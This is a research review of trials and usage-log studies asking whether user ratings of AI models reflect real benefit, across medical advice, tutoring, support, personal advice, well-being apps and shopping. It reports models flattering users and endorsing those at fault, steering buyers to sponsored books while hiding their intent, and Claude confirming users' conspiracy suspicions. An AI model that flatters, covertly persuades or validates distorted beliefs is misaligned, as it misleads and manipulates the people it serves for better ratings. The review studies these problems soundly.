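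The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than participants with models. If a third of the participants with models named one, the control group's rate would be about 47%. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing the right course of action, and participants overall were right about 43% of the time. The models alone averaged 56.3%. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

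After the task, participants rated their trust in language models and how likely they were to recommend them to family and friends, which is close to the net promoter question. Both ratings were about language models in general, so they can't show whether a person knew that a particular piece of advice was sound. The trial provides more evidence about a different proxy, the model's own test score. For some scenarios, models scored above 80% on matching questions from medical licensing exams, while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the scenario right.

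Simulated patients also predicted real users' results poorly. When GPT-4o played the participant, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results showed no relationship to those of real people across scenarios. A developer who had tested only the model, or only the model with a simulated user, would have approved an assistant that did not help real users.

Newer models may do better, and a model that asks about missing symptoms could recover some of the first loss. Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether better medical knowledge alone would help people. Their figures support that doubt, because a more knowledgeable model doesn't help a patient who picks the wrong suggestion from its list. Their participants were also reading about common conditions in a made-up case, whereas someone in actual pain might describe it more fully or might panic.

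### Practice scores and exam scores

Homework answers are right or wrong, so when a pupil works with an assistant, they look like an objective result. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested whether that result means the pupil has learned anything. They ran a randomised trial in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the trial included nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

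Some pupils practised with GPT Base, a version of GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions meant to protect learning, and a control group had neither. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than in the control group. When the researchers took the assistants away, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, but those who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm.

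The practice score was a poor proxy for learning with both assistants. It rose sharply with GPT Base, which left pupils worse at doing mathematics on their own. It more than doubled with GPT Tutor, but exam scores did not rise by anything close to that. A school using practice scores to choose between the two assistants would still have chosen the better one, but a school using them to choose between GPT Base and no assistant would have chosen wrongly.

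Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the pupils who used AI, even the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. A pupil who can follow every line of a clear solution has good reason to feel that she understands it, but she doesn't find out whether she could have produced it until she has to write one herself.

Whether the unassisted exam is the right criterion depends on the pupil's interests. If she will always have an assistant and only needs correct answers, her score in assisted practice is the better measure. Assisted results are hard to defend as the criterion for school mathematics, because later lessons build on earlier ones and someone has to notice when the assistant is wrong. They are easier to defend for a shopkeeper who wants one spreadsheet formula and never intends to learn how it works.

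### Customer support, where the measures agreed

Elsewhere, satisfaction and results have improved together. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support workers for a Fortune 500 software company that was introducing an AI assistant. The assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, read customers' messages and suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. The company gave workers access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. This comparison is weaker than random assignment but much better than comparing workers keen to use the assistant with everyone else.

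Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, mostly because they worked faster, though the share of chats they resolved also rose slightly. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most, about 30%. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* shows workers with access reaching about 3.2 resolutions an hour at the ten-month mark, compared with about 2.6 for those without.

Customers also seemed happier. Their messages became more positive, and they asked to speak to a manager less often. Neither change directly measures the customers' interests, but customers usually ask for a manager when they think something has gone wrong, and they do so without being asked for a rating. The drop in these requests, together with the rise in resolutions, is fairly convincing evidence that the service improved.

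The most skilled workers were an exception to the average result. They became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. Even so, they followed the assistant's suggestions more closely over time. A company that used the rate at which workers followed suggestions as its satisfaction score would have concluded that the tool was helping its best workers, when it was slightly reducing the quality of their conversations.

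Software outages showed how support workers performed without their assistant, as the exam had done for pupils in the mathematics trial. Workers who had used the assistant still performed better during outages than they had before they got it, and the improvement was larger for those who had used it longer. They had apparently learned from it, unlike the pupils with GPT Base. One plausible reason is that the workers had to decide whether each suggestion suited the customer, and they could tell from the customer's next message whether they had been right.

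Workers often have favourable opinions of such tools. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, reports a staff survey in which 71% agreed that the assistant's suggestions were helpful to their work and 64% agreed that they were good. Even a mediocre draft can save typing, which could explain the difference.

Ratings and results can also agree in fully automated support. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports A/B tests of five AI agents that deal directly with customers. One agent simulates instalment plans for customers who are behind on personal loans. Its best version raised tNPS, a net promoter score for the individual interaction, by 40 points. The share of customers who managed without a human also rose, as did the share of cases resolved. Failures to use the customer's account details fell by 15 percentage points, and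 failures of empathy fell by 11.

Because assignment was random, the new agent probably caused these gains, and using a customer's actual account details should generally help her. But a debt can remain unresolved after the conversation about it is recorded as resolved. A borrower can be delighted with a repayment plan that she won't be able to keep up, and her satisfaction, self-service and resolved case would all be recorded months before she missed her first instalment.

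### When users can judge results for themselves

A user can mark an assistant down only for mistakes she notices before she gives her rating. Suppose she approves of every answer unless she has noticed a mistake. Then:

Share of positive ratings = 1 − (share of answers that are wrong × chance that she notices a mistake in time)

Suppose users rate an answer positively unless they notice a mistake. An assistant that is wrong 10% of the time gets 91% positive ratings if users notice 90% of its mistakes. One that is wrong 30% of the time gets 94% if users notice only 20% of its mistakes. Ratings rank the more accurate assistant higher only if users also notice fewer mistakes in its answers. An update can therefore raise the score by making mistakes harder to notice, as well as by removing them.

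Quick feedback is the first of three things that make mistakes easier to notice in time. Someone who asks for directions to the station knows within minutes whether the directions were right. In Liang and colleagues' online shop, ratings of the assistant trained on immediate feedback fell sharply once buyers knew what they had bought. Feedback on the wrong advice about a haemorrhage comes too late to be included in any survey.

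The particular user also has to be able to recognize the errors. Anyone can see that a program has crashed, but it is mainly a security expert who can see that a program that works today will leak customers' passwords next year. Expertise therefore lets a person judge more kinds of answers, although it doesn't protect her completely, as the skilled support workers found. The pupils had a different problem, because they couldn't tell from a correct practice answer that they hadn't learned the method.

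The remaining condition is that checking should be cheap. A user has reason to check an answer when:

(chance she gives to its being wrong) × (loss if she relies on a wrong answer) > cost of checking

A freelancer might ask an assistant whether she can deduct the cost of a new desk from her taxes. Relying on a wrong answer would cost her £200, and asking an accountant costs £15. If she thinks the assistant has a 20% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is £40 and she should ask the accountant. If its confident tone persuades her that the chance is 5%, the expected loss is £10 and she won't. The assistant's real error rate might be 20% in both cases, so a change of tone alone can reduce checking and improve the ratings.

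METR's first trial suggests that these conditions are enough for users to judge whether an answer worked, but not how much the assistant helped. The developers had quick feedback, knew their projects intimately and rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions. They were well placed to judge whether a piece of code was good. But to judge whether AI had saved them time, they needed to know how long the same work would have taken without it, which they had not seen and could not determine from their expertise.

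A company can match its questions to what its users are able to know. For a password reset, asking the customer right away whether she can now log in is about as good a check as any. For tax advice, the company would do better to have an accountant review a sample of answers, and to ask the freelancer again after she has filed her return. To learn whether the assistant saves people time, the company would need to withhold it from some users at random for a period. METR's second experiment shows how difficult that has become, so a company would be wise to run the comparison before its users become unwilling to give up the assistant.

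## Experiments on advice, agreement and persuasion

The freelancer will eventually learn whether the tax office accepts her deduction, but someone who asks an assistant whether she was wrong to leave her sister off a guest list may never get an answer as clear. She gives only her own side of the story and will probably like a reply that agrees with it. Researchers who test such advice have to pick a criterion that reasonable people could dispute, and they have picked very different ones.

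### How often models take the user's side

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users more than the facts or their own good would justify. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, an article in *Science*, measured one form of it in 11 models. These included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama 3, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. A language model classified each reply by whether it explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do:

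Action endorsement rate = 100 × (replies that explicitly affirm the action) ÷ (replies that explicitly affirm it or explicitly don't)

The researchers used three collections of messages. One came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong.

| Messages | Number | People's endorsement rate | Models' average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
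| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers the voters had condemned | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal actions | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

The article gives the gap in the first row as 48% and plots it as a difference from the human rate, so the 87% is based on reading the gap as 48 percentage points. The 0% in the second row follows from how the researchers chose the posts.

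These rates leave out the many replies that took no explicit position. For the typical model, the rates are based on 885 of the 3,027 advice requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. An endorsement rate of 47% on the harmful statements therefore means that models explicitly approved in roughly a tenth of all replies to those statements. Replies without an explicit position weren't necessarily harmless, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpreted a "neutral" reply as a sign of approval.

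Endorsement can be appropriate, for example when a person asks whether to sign up for an evening class. The human replies to the general requests were also not a neutral standard, since they came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, according to an earlier version of the article with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The Reddit disputes are better evidence of sycophancy because the voters had agreed that the writer was at fault.

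### What agreement did to people in a dispute

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes where voters had condemned the writer but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a live model. The researchers set the model either to endorse the participant's actions or to disapprove of them. The endorsing version endorsed participants' actions about as often as leading commercial systems endorse those of their users.

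The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply, compared with a critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, with varied tone | Imagined dispute, with varied source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
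| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the experiments on tone and on real conflicts, participants also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity 6% to 9% more. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. A developer who chose between the two versions by rated quality, trust or intention to return would pick the sycophantic one.

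One of the two experiments with imagined disputes also varied the reply's style, and the other varied who participants were told had written it. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling participants that a person had written the reply made them rate it higher and trust it more, but didn't change how much it influenced them. A low trust rating therefore doesn't mean that an assistant has little influence.

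Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three other experiments, where people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If a company tried to detect flattery by asking users whether its assistant was fair, a sycophantic assistant would probably score well.

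The main weakness of Cheng and colleagues' experiments is that they had no neutral reply for comparison, so the gap between the groups may have arisen because endorsement made people more stubborn, because criticism made them more contrite, or both. A later experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral assistant. Among its 1,099 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because blame and perspective-taking are not the same as willingness to apologise, but it suggests that criticism may have produced a good part of the difference.

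### Whether apologising is good for the user

Willingness to repair a relationship is a questionable measure of a user's interest, because an apology mainly benefits the person who receives it. Gabriel distinguishes a person's interest from moral values, and an assistant that persuades a man to admit he lied to a colleague may be doing the right thing while leaving him somewhat worse off.

There is still a decent case for the criterion. Most people want to keep their friends and families, which is harder for someone who mistakenly believes she did nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. On an informed-preference account, that is a loss to the user because she has less of the relevant information when deciding what to do. In the imagined disputes, the voters' verdict also gave some independent reason to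 think an apology was due.

The real conflicts had no such verdict. In the earlier version, Cheng and colleagues say they asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts so that participants' beliefs could shift and nobody would have to relive a distressing one. Some of those participants had probably done nothing wrong. The critical model still found fault with them, and the researchers counted any apology it encouraged as a good result.

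This could mislead a developer. Suppose that 60 of 100 users were at fault in a dispute and that, as in the letters, 75% of people apologise after criticism and 50% after endorsement.

| Assistant | Apologies from the 60 at fault | Apologies from the 40 not at fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses everyone | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Criticises everyone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Criticises only those at fault | 45 | 20 | 65 |

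The assistant that criticises everyone gets the highest total, but the third assistant gives better advice. The third leads to just as many warranted apologies without pushing ten blameless people to apologise, some of whom might be making peace with someone who mistreats them. A fair test would score people at fault and blameless people separately, and somebody would have to hear both sides to tell them apart.

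The experiments are stronger evidence about ratings than about harm. They show that people rate a reply more highly when it endorses them, even in disputes where outsiders agree they were wrong. The researchers measured intentions right after the conversation, so it is unknown whether the participants were worse off a month later.

### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer than the earlier experiments had and included a neutral assistant, which those experiments lacked. Between January and April 2026, they ran five studies with versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how they responded to the user's views. The sycophantic version agreed with the user and supported their reasoning. For the neutral version, a second call to the model removed any remaining praise or validation from the draft reply. A third version, used in two of the studies,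 questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments.

In the longest study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to one of these assistants or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, so the effects of agreement may be larger than in ordinary use.

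Participants felt more understood by the sycophantic assistant than by the neutral one, and the difference grew over the three weeks. They also found conversations with the sycophantic assistant more helpful and felt better after them. It would have scored much higher than the neutral one on a typical satisfaction survey.

The effects outside the conversations were small. Compared with people who had the neutral assistant, users of the sycophantic one didn't differ significantly in how understood they felt by other people, in intellectual humility, or in rating themselves above the average person. They also spent as much time with others. But they were 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to treating the assistant as equal to friends and family as a source of personal advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with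 5.70).

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower social satisfaction to people comparing the assistant with those around them. People in the neutral group felt more understood by those around them than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. The narrower gap was statistically associated with lower social satisfaction, but the researchers randomised which assistant people used, not the size of the gap, so this explanation is less certain than the effect itself.

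It is hard to say how bad this is. A hedonist would count lower satisfaction as a small loss. Someone who values relationships in themselves would want to know whether the friendships had suffered, but the researchers did not ask the friends. The participants' conversations may have been as good as before, but judged by a higher standard. That would fit an earlier result in the same series, in which 592 people discussed a problem with an assistant and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to be understood, and were more inclined to feel they had talked about the problem enough.

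In another of the studies, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, presented without labels, and then voted for the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a further study of 391 people, users rated the sycophantic version well above the neutral one for making them feel recognised and cared for, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

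A company could use that split by asking users separately how understood they felt and how useful the advice was. It could then notice when an update raised only the first rating, whereas a single question about satisfaction would combine the two. Separate questions would not fully solve the problem, though, because in the three-week study, where people had longer to get used to the sycophantic assistant, they also rated its conversations as more helpful.

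People's general mood did not differ between assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this consistent with several other recent studies of similar length. These include work by Phang and colleagues on emotional use of ChatGPT, work by Kirk and colleagues on relationships between people and AI, and a British trial that measured whether people took an assistant's advice and how they felt afterwards.

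### Following advice without feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports this trial. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran it with a representative sample of 2,302 people. Each participant picked health, careers or relationships and answered some questions about that topic. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with the May 2024 release of GPT-4o.

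In eight of the versions, the model discussed the participant's chosen subject and gave advice. These eight covered every combination of three settings:

- a minimal safety instruction or a fuller one that drew on psychological therapies;
- general advice or specific steps to take;
- no access to the participant's personal details and answers, or full access.

In the ninth version, the control, participants talked to the model about their hobbies and interests.

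Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice. The figure was 77.7% when the model had their personal details and 73.6% when it didn't. The other two settings made no reliable difference. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, and the rate was also above 60% for the highest-stakes advice.

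But 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed advice, although nobody had told the model to give them any. Perhaps it suggested a recipe or a running route. This shows how loose the measure is, since people can truthfully say they followed advice when they did something minor or something they had planned anyway. The difference of 16 percentage points between the groups is more informative than the 75.6%.

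Receiving advice temporarily lowered users' well-being, and at the follow-up Luettgau and colleagues found no difference in well-being between the advice groups and the group that had chatted about hobbies. A company that counted followed advice as a success would have recorded a success for three-quarters of users in the advice groups, with no evidence that they felt better than the hobby group.

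Whether the advice was useless depends on what the control group can show. Let a be the effect of an advice conversation on well-being, compared with no conversation at all, and h the effect of a hobby conversation. The trial measures:

Observed difference = a − h

The difference between the groups would be zero if neither conversation had any effect, but also if both raised well-being by 0.3 points or both lowered it by 0.3. Comparing advice with the hobby group rules out a detectable *extra* benefit from advice, at least on average and on these scales. It can't show whether talking to the model was better or worse than spending 20 minutes some other way.

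The groups also differed in subject matter, since the hobby group spent its time on something enjoyable while the advice groups thought about problems such as a health worry or a strained marriage. That alone could explain the temporary fall in well-being. To isolate the effect of the advice, the researchers would have needed a group that discussed its problems with a model that gave no advice. They could have answered a more practical question with a group that took the same problems to a friend, since the assistant might replace that friend.

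General well-being is also not a sensitive measure of one conversation's value. A woman who follows sound advice to get a mole checked may gain a great deal and feel no happier three weeks later. People whose model had their details reported higher well-being at the follow-up than people whose model did not, which is a small piece of evidence in favour of personalisation. Both groups discussed their problems, so using conversations about hobbies as a control doesn't affect that comparison.

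Poor advice could also explain the lack of benefit, but the evidence suggests the advice was fairly good. Software screened the model's replies and replaced harmful ones before participants saw them, and only 0.09% of messages were potentially harmful. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, judged replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline without knowing who or what had written them. They ranked GPT-4o and GPT-5 above even the most popular human comment, and the gap grew when they considered likely long-term benefit. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on most qualities, though GPT-5 seemed slightly less sycophantic.

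These raters were predicting benefits, and nobody followed up with the people who had written the posts. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may not strictly be experts. The posts may also have been in the models' training data. The two studies are still compatible, because advice can look excellent to an experienced reader, and the recipient can follow it, without any visible change in a general measure of well-being.

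### An app designed to improve well-being

A product built to improve well-being might do better than GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested one such product, a mobile app called Flourish, in autumn 2024. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they are feeling, talks with them briefly and recommends an activity, such as writing in a journal or paying someone a compliment. Many of the activities are meant to bring users into contact with other people.

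The trial randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American colleges either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to wait for access. Students with the app used it 3.5 days a week on average. By the sixth week, they reported positive feelings about a third of a standard deviation higher than the waiting group did. Their loneliness had fallen faster, and their resilience and sense of belonging had grown more. Mindfulness and a broad measure of flourishing, which includes meaning and relationships, declined in the waiting group but held steady among students with the app.

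The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Cachia and colleagues suggest this is because the students were not a clinical group and used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week. The trial measured about a dozen outcomes, and most of the significant results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, so one or two of the gains could be due to chance.

These results look more favourable than the British ones, but the different control groups may explain part of the contrast. A waiting group has no conversation, so h is zero and the trial measures a alone, which includes the effects of attention, a regular routine, and expecting an app called Flourish to help. GPT-4o's advice might also have shown small gains over waiting, and Flourish might have shown none over a chatbot about hobbies. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects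 of general engagement.

Two of the trial's authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. The other authors, who recruited the students and collected the data, declared no conflicts of interest. Random assignment and a plan registered in advance limit how far these interests could affect the result, but an independent trial with an active control group would be more convincing.

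The trial is a rare case in which users' opinions and a slower measure moved in the same direction. When the researchers asked students what using the app had been like, 58% of those whose answers they analysed mentioned better well-being without being prompted. The same students also filled in the well-being scales, which weakens this evidence, because a student who believed the app had helped her would probably say so both times.

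### Recommendations with a hidden sponsor

A shopping assistant may well have a reason to favour one outcome for the user over another, unlike the assistants in the trials of advice and well-being. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book they could keep from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

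The promotion took five forms. Random choice among the books would have led 20% of people to a sponsored one.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that showed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
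| Chat that tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat that tried to persuade while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers calculated the accuracy in the last column as the share of sponsored books among those each participant believed the system had favoured. Anyone who noticed no favouritism scored zero. Most participants noticed none, including more than three-quarters of those whom the chat openly tried to persuade. The warning and labels nearly doubled the accuracy, but the accompanying drop in sponsored choices, from 61.2% to 55.5%, could easily be due to chance.

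The persuasive chat raised the share of sponsored choices by 39 percentage points over the search page, so it led at least 39 of every 100 people to a book they would not otherwise have picked. The usual scores did not reveal this effect. People in every chat group, including those the model steered, were more satisfied with the experience than people who used search, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it within a month.

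The researchers also measured how much participants valued the book by letting each of them keep it or exchange it for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, and no two groups differed significantly. By this measure, people whom the model had persuaded to choose a book valued it about as much as others valued a book they had found for themselves.

Satisfaction ratings couldn't reveal the steering because the model both changed which book the person chose and gave her reasons to like it. She then rated the book against an impression the model had helped to form. She never saw the choice she would have made without the sales talk, so she couldn't compare the two. Programmers in METR's first trial were in a similar position when they judged how much time AI had saved them.

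Salvi and colleagues could measure the steering only because they chose the sponsored books at random and could compare groups. A retailer could do the same by randomly varying which products its assistant promotes to a small share of shoppers. The retailer would learn how strongly the assistant influences purchases, even if no customer complained.

Equal satisfaction may also mean little harm was done. Books were sponsored at random, so the promoted ones were no worse on average than the rest, and many readers would be happy with any of several novels. In a real shop, sponsors choose which products to promote, and they might favour those that are overpriced or hard to sell. The experiment shows that the method works on buyers, but it doesn't measure what they would lose if the products were bad.

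Afterwards, the researchers told everyone which books had been sponsored and offered the same exchange again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasive chats. If about 35% had kept it before, that is roughly one in seven of those people. The share also fell by 3.2 points in the neutral chat, where the model had not tried to persuade, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points on the search page.

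People made the second choice knowing about the promotion, so it is closer to an informed preference than the first. Judged by that choice, most buyers stood by their original decision. But they had learned about the seller's motives, not the book's quality, so some may have given up a book they would have enjoyed because they resented the manipulation. Nobody checked later who had read their book. If autonomy is what matters, such a check wouldn't settle the question anyway, because most people had first chosen without knowing that the assistant was pushing them towards that choice.

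### Comparing the criteria

The trials used different criteria, which correspond to different accounts of what is good for a person.

| Trial | Criterion | Who supplied it | When | Closest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Willingness to repair a relationship | The user | Straight after one conversation | Moral values, or relationships as a good |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Satisfaction with other people | The user | During three weeks of use | Hedonism, or relationships as a good |
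| Luettgau and colleagues | General well-being | The user | Two to three weeks after one conversation | Hedonism |
| Kumar and colleagues | Predicted long-term benefit | Experienced advice-givers | On reading the advice | An outsider's view of well-being |
| Cachia and colleagues | Mood, loneliness and flourishing | The user | During six weeks of use | Hedonism and a list of goods |
| Salvi and colleagues | Keeping the book after disclosure | The user, by a choice | Minutes after the purchase | Informed preference |

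An assistant could easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Experienced raters judged GPT-4o's advice favorably, but the advice made no difference to general well-being. A sycophantic version of the same model left people's mood unchanged over three weeks but made them a little less satisfied with their friends. These results are compatible because everything in a person's life affects a broad measure such as general well-being, so it will miss small effects that a narrow question detects. However, people can reasonably doubt whether a change in the answer to a narrow question is bad for the user.

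Almost all the criteria also came from the same person who rated the assistant. A cheerful participant would tend to give high marks to both, so agreement between the ratings and the criteria proves little, and disagreement is more informative. In the three-week study of sycophancy, people gave the assistant higher ratings and their social lives lower ones, which makes the study more persuasive than its small effects suggest.

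A trial could avoid much of the dispute over criteria by letting each user set her own before she sees any advice. The woman who left her sister off the guest list, for example, might say that she wants them to be on speaking terms by Christmas. The researchers would randomly assign her an assistant, record her rating of it, and ask both sisters in January whether they were speaking. Such a trial would have to be large. If half of all users reached their goals with the ordinary assistant and 55% did with a better one, the trial would need about 1,560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or more than 3,100 in total before allowing for people who don't reply.

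## What usage logs show

A trial with the two sisters would take months and need thousands of people. Companies already hold logs of millions of conversations in which users brought real problems to an assistant. But those users chose what to ask, nobody randomly assigned the answers, and the logs usually end before anyone knows how the users' problems turned out.

### How often conversations risk disempowering users

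*Who's in Charge?*, the January 2026 study of Claude conversations, used two separate samples. The researchers used 1.5 million random conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 to estimate how common certain problems were. They used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025 to find out what users thought of conversations with those problems. The rated sample is a poor guide to how common a problem is, because people who press a rating button aren't typical users.

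The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for distortion in the rest, from none to severe. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of the December conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer.

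The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with roughly 5% of those on health and wellness and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A company that tracked only its overall average could easily miss a serious decline in its relationship advice.

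In conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, Claude usually agreed too readily with the user and rarely invented facts. In the worst cases, it confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Users typically asked for this confirmation, then added to the story as the conversation went on.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the December conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Many of those actions involved sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached the user to write. One typical comment afterwards was "It wasn't me." No conversation in this sample showed signs of a distorted value judgement.

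*Who's in Charge?* treats these rates as likely lower bounds because many regrets go unreported. That is reasonable if the classifier rarely flags harm where there was none. The rates are so low that even a few false positives per 10,000 conversations would inflate them substantially.

### How users rated them

The researchers compared the thumbs positivity rate of each type of conversation with the average for all rated conversations.

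| What the classifier found in the conversation | Thumbs positivity |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made value judgements that were not her own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | Well below average |

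The third row includes value judgements because these figures come from the rated sample, not the December sample, which contained none. The researchers found the same pattern across all topics, so it didn't arise merely because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

The second row probably differs from the last two because of whether users knew that something had gone wrong. A user who loses a friend after sending a message that Claude wrote can see the result, but a user whose assistant has praised her for concluding that her neighbours are spying on her thinks she has learned something important. Most users in the December sample who had adopted distorted beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret.

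If a is the share of harmed users who have noticed the harm, then:

Positivity among harmed users = a × (positivity among those who noticed) + (1 − a) × (positivity among those who did not)

Suppose the average thumbs-up rate for all conversations is 75%. Harmed users who have noticed the harm give a thumbs-up 20% of the time, and those who haven't give one 85% of the time because they enjoyed being agreed with. The harmful conversations will then score above average as long as fewer than about 15% of harmed users have noticed the harm.

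The pattern in the table also depends on how the classifier recognises harm. It often identifies a regretted action from the user's own words, and a user who has just written that she regrets following the advice is unlikely to press thumbs-up. It identifies distorted beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and users who say this tend to give good ratings. The ratings therefore don't show how a typical harmed user would rate the conversation, because users who kept their regret to themselves are missing from the last two rows. Even so, the ratings show that a company relying on thumbs would get no warning about users who were misled and grateful.

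### What the ratings can't settle

More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's. But an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one, and the analysis of ratings compares conversations on either side of the line between the two. Errors also matter more when problems are rare. If five conversations in 1,000 have a real problem and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, about half of the flagged conversations will have been flagged by mistake.

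Flagged conversations became more common in the rated sample over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The sharp rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers couldn't attribute it to those models. Users chose whether to rate their conversations, and the mix of people who did so may have changed. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, they may have had less reason to rate technical chats, leaving personal ones as a larger share of the sample.

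All the conversations were with Claude, and the researchers expect rates to differ at other companies because both the models and their users differ.

The most serious gap is that nobody rated an alternative answer. A woman who received a complete script for confronting her mother might have been just as pleased with an assistant that first asked her what she wanted to say. Users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up doesn't show which part they liked. Many of the flagged conversations were long, some with more than 100 exchanges, and people who dislike an assistant tend to leave sooner.

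Experiments on flattery provide a comparison that usage logs lack. Cheng and colleagues, and later Ibrahim and colleagues, randomly assigned people to more or less agreeable assistants, and the more agreeable ones got higher ratings. This makes it more likely that Claude users were also rewarding agreement. The experiments are less relevant to scripts and moral verdicts, which an assistant can provide without flattering anyone.

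### Whether users reasonably wanted to defer

A more charitable reading is that users gave good ratings because they wanted someone else to decide and were right to. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that the ratings could partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer. It compares disempowerment potential to a visit to the doctor, where the patient gives up some control and usually benefits.

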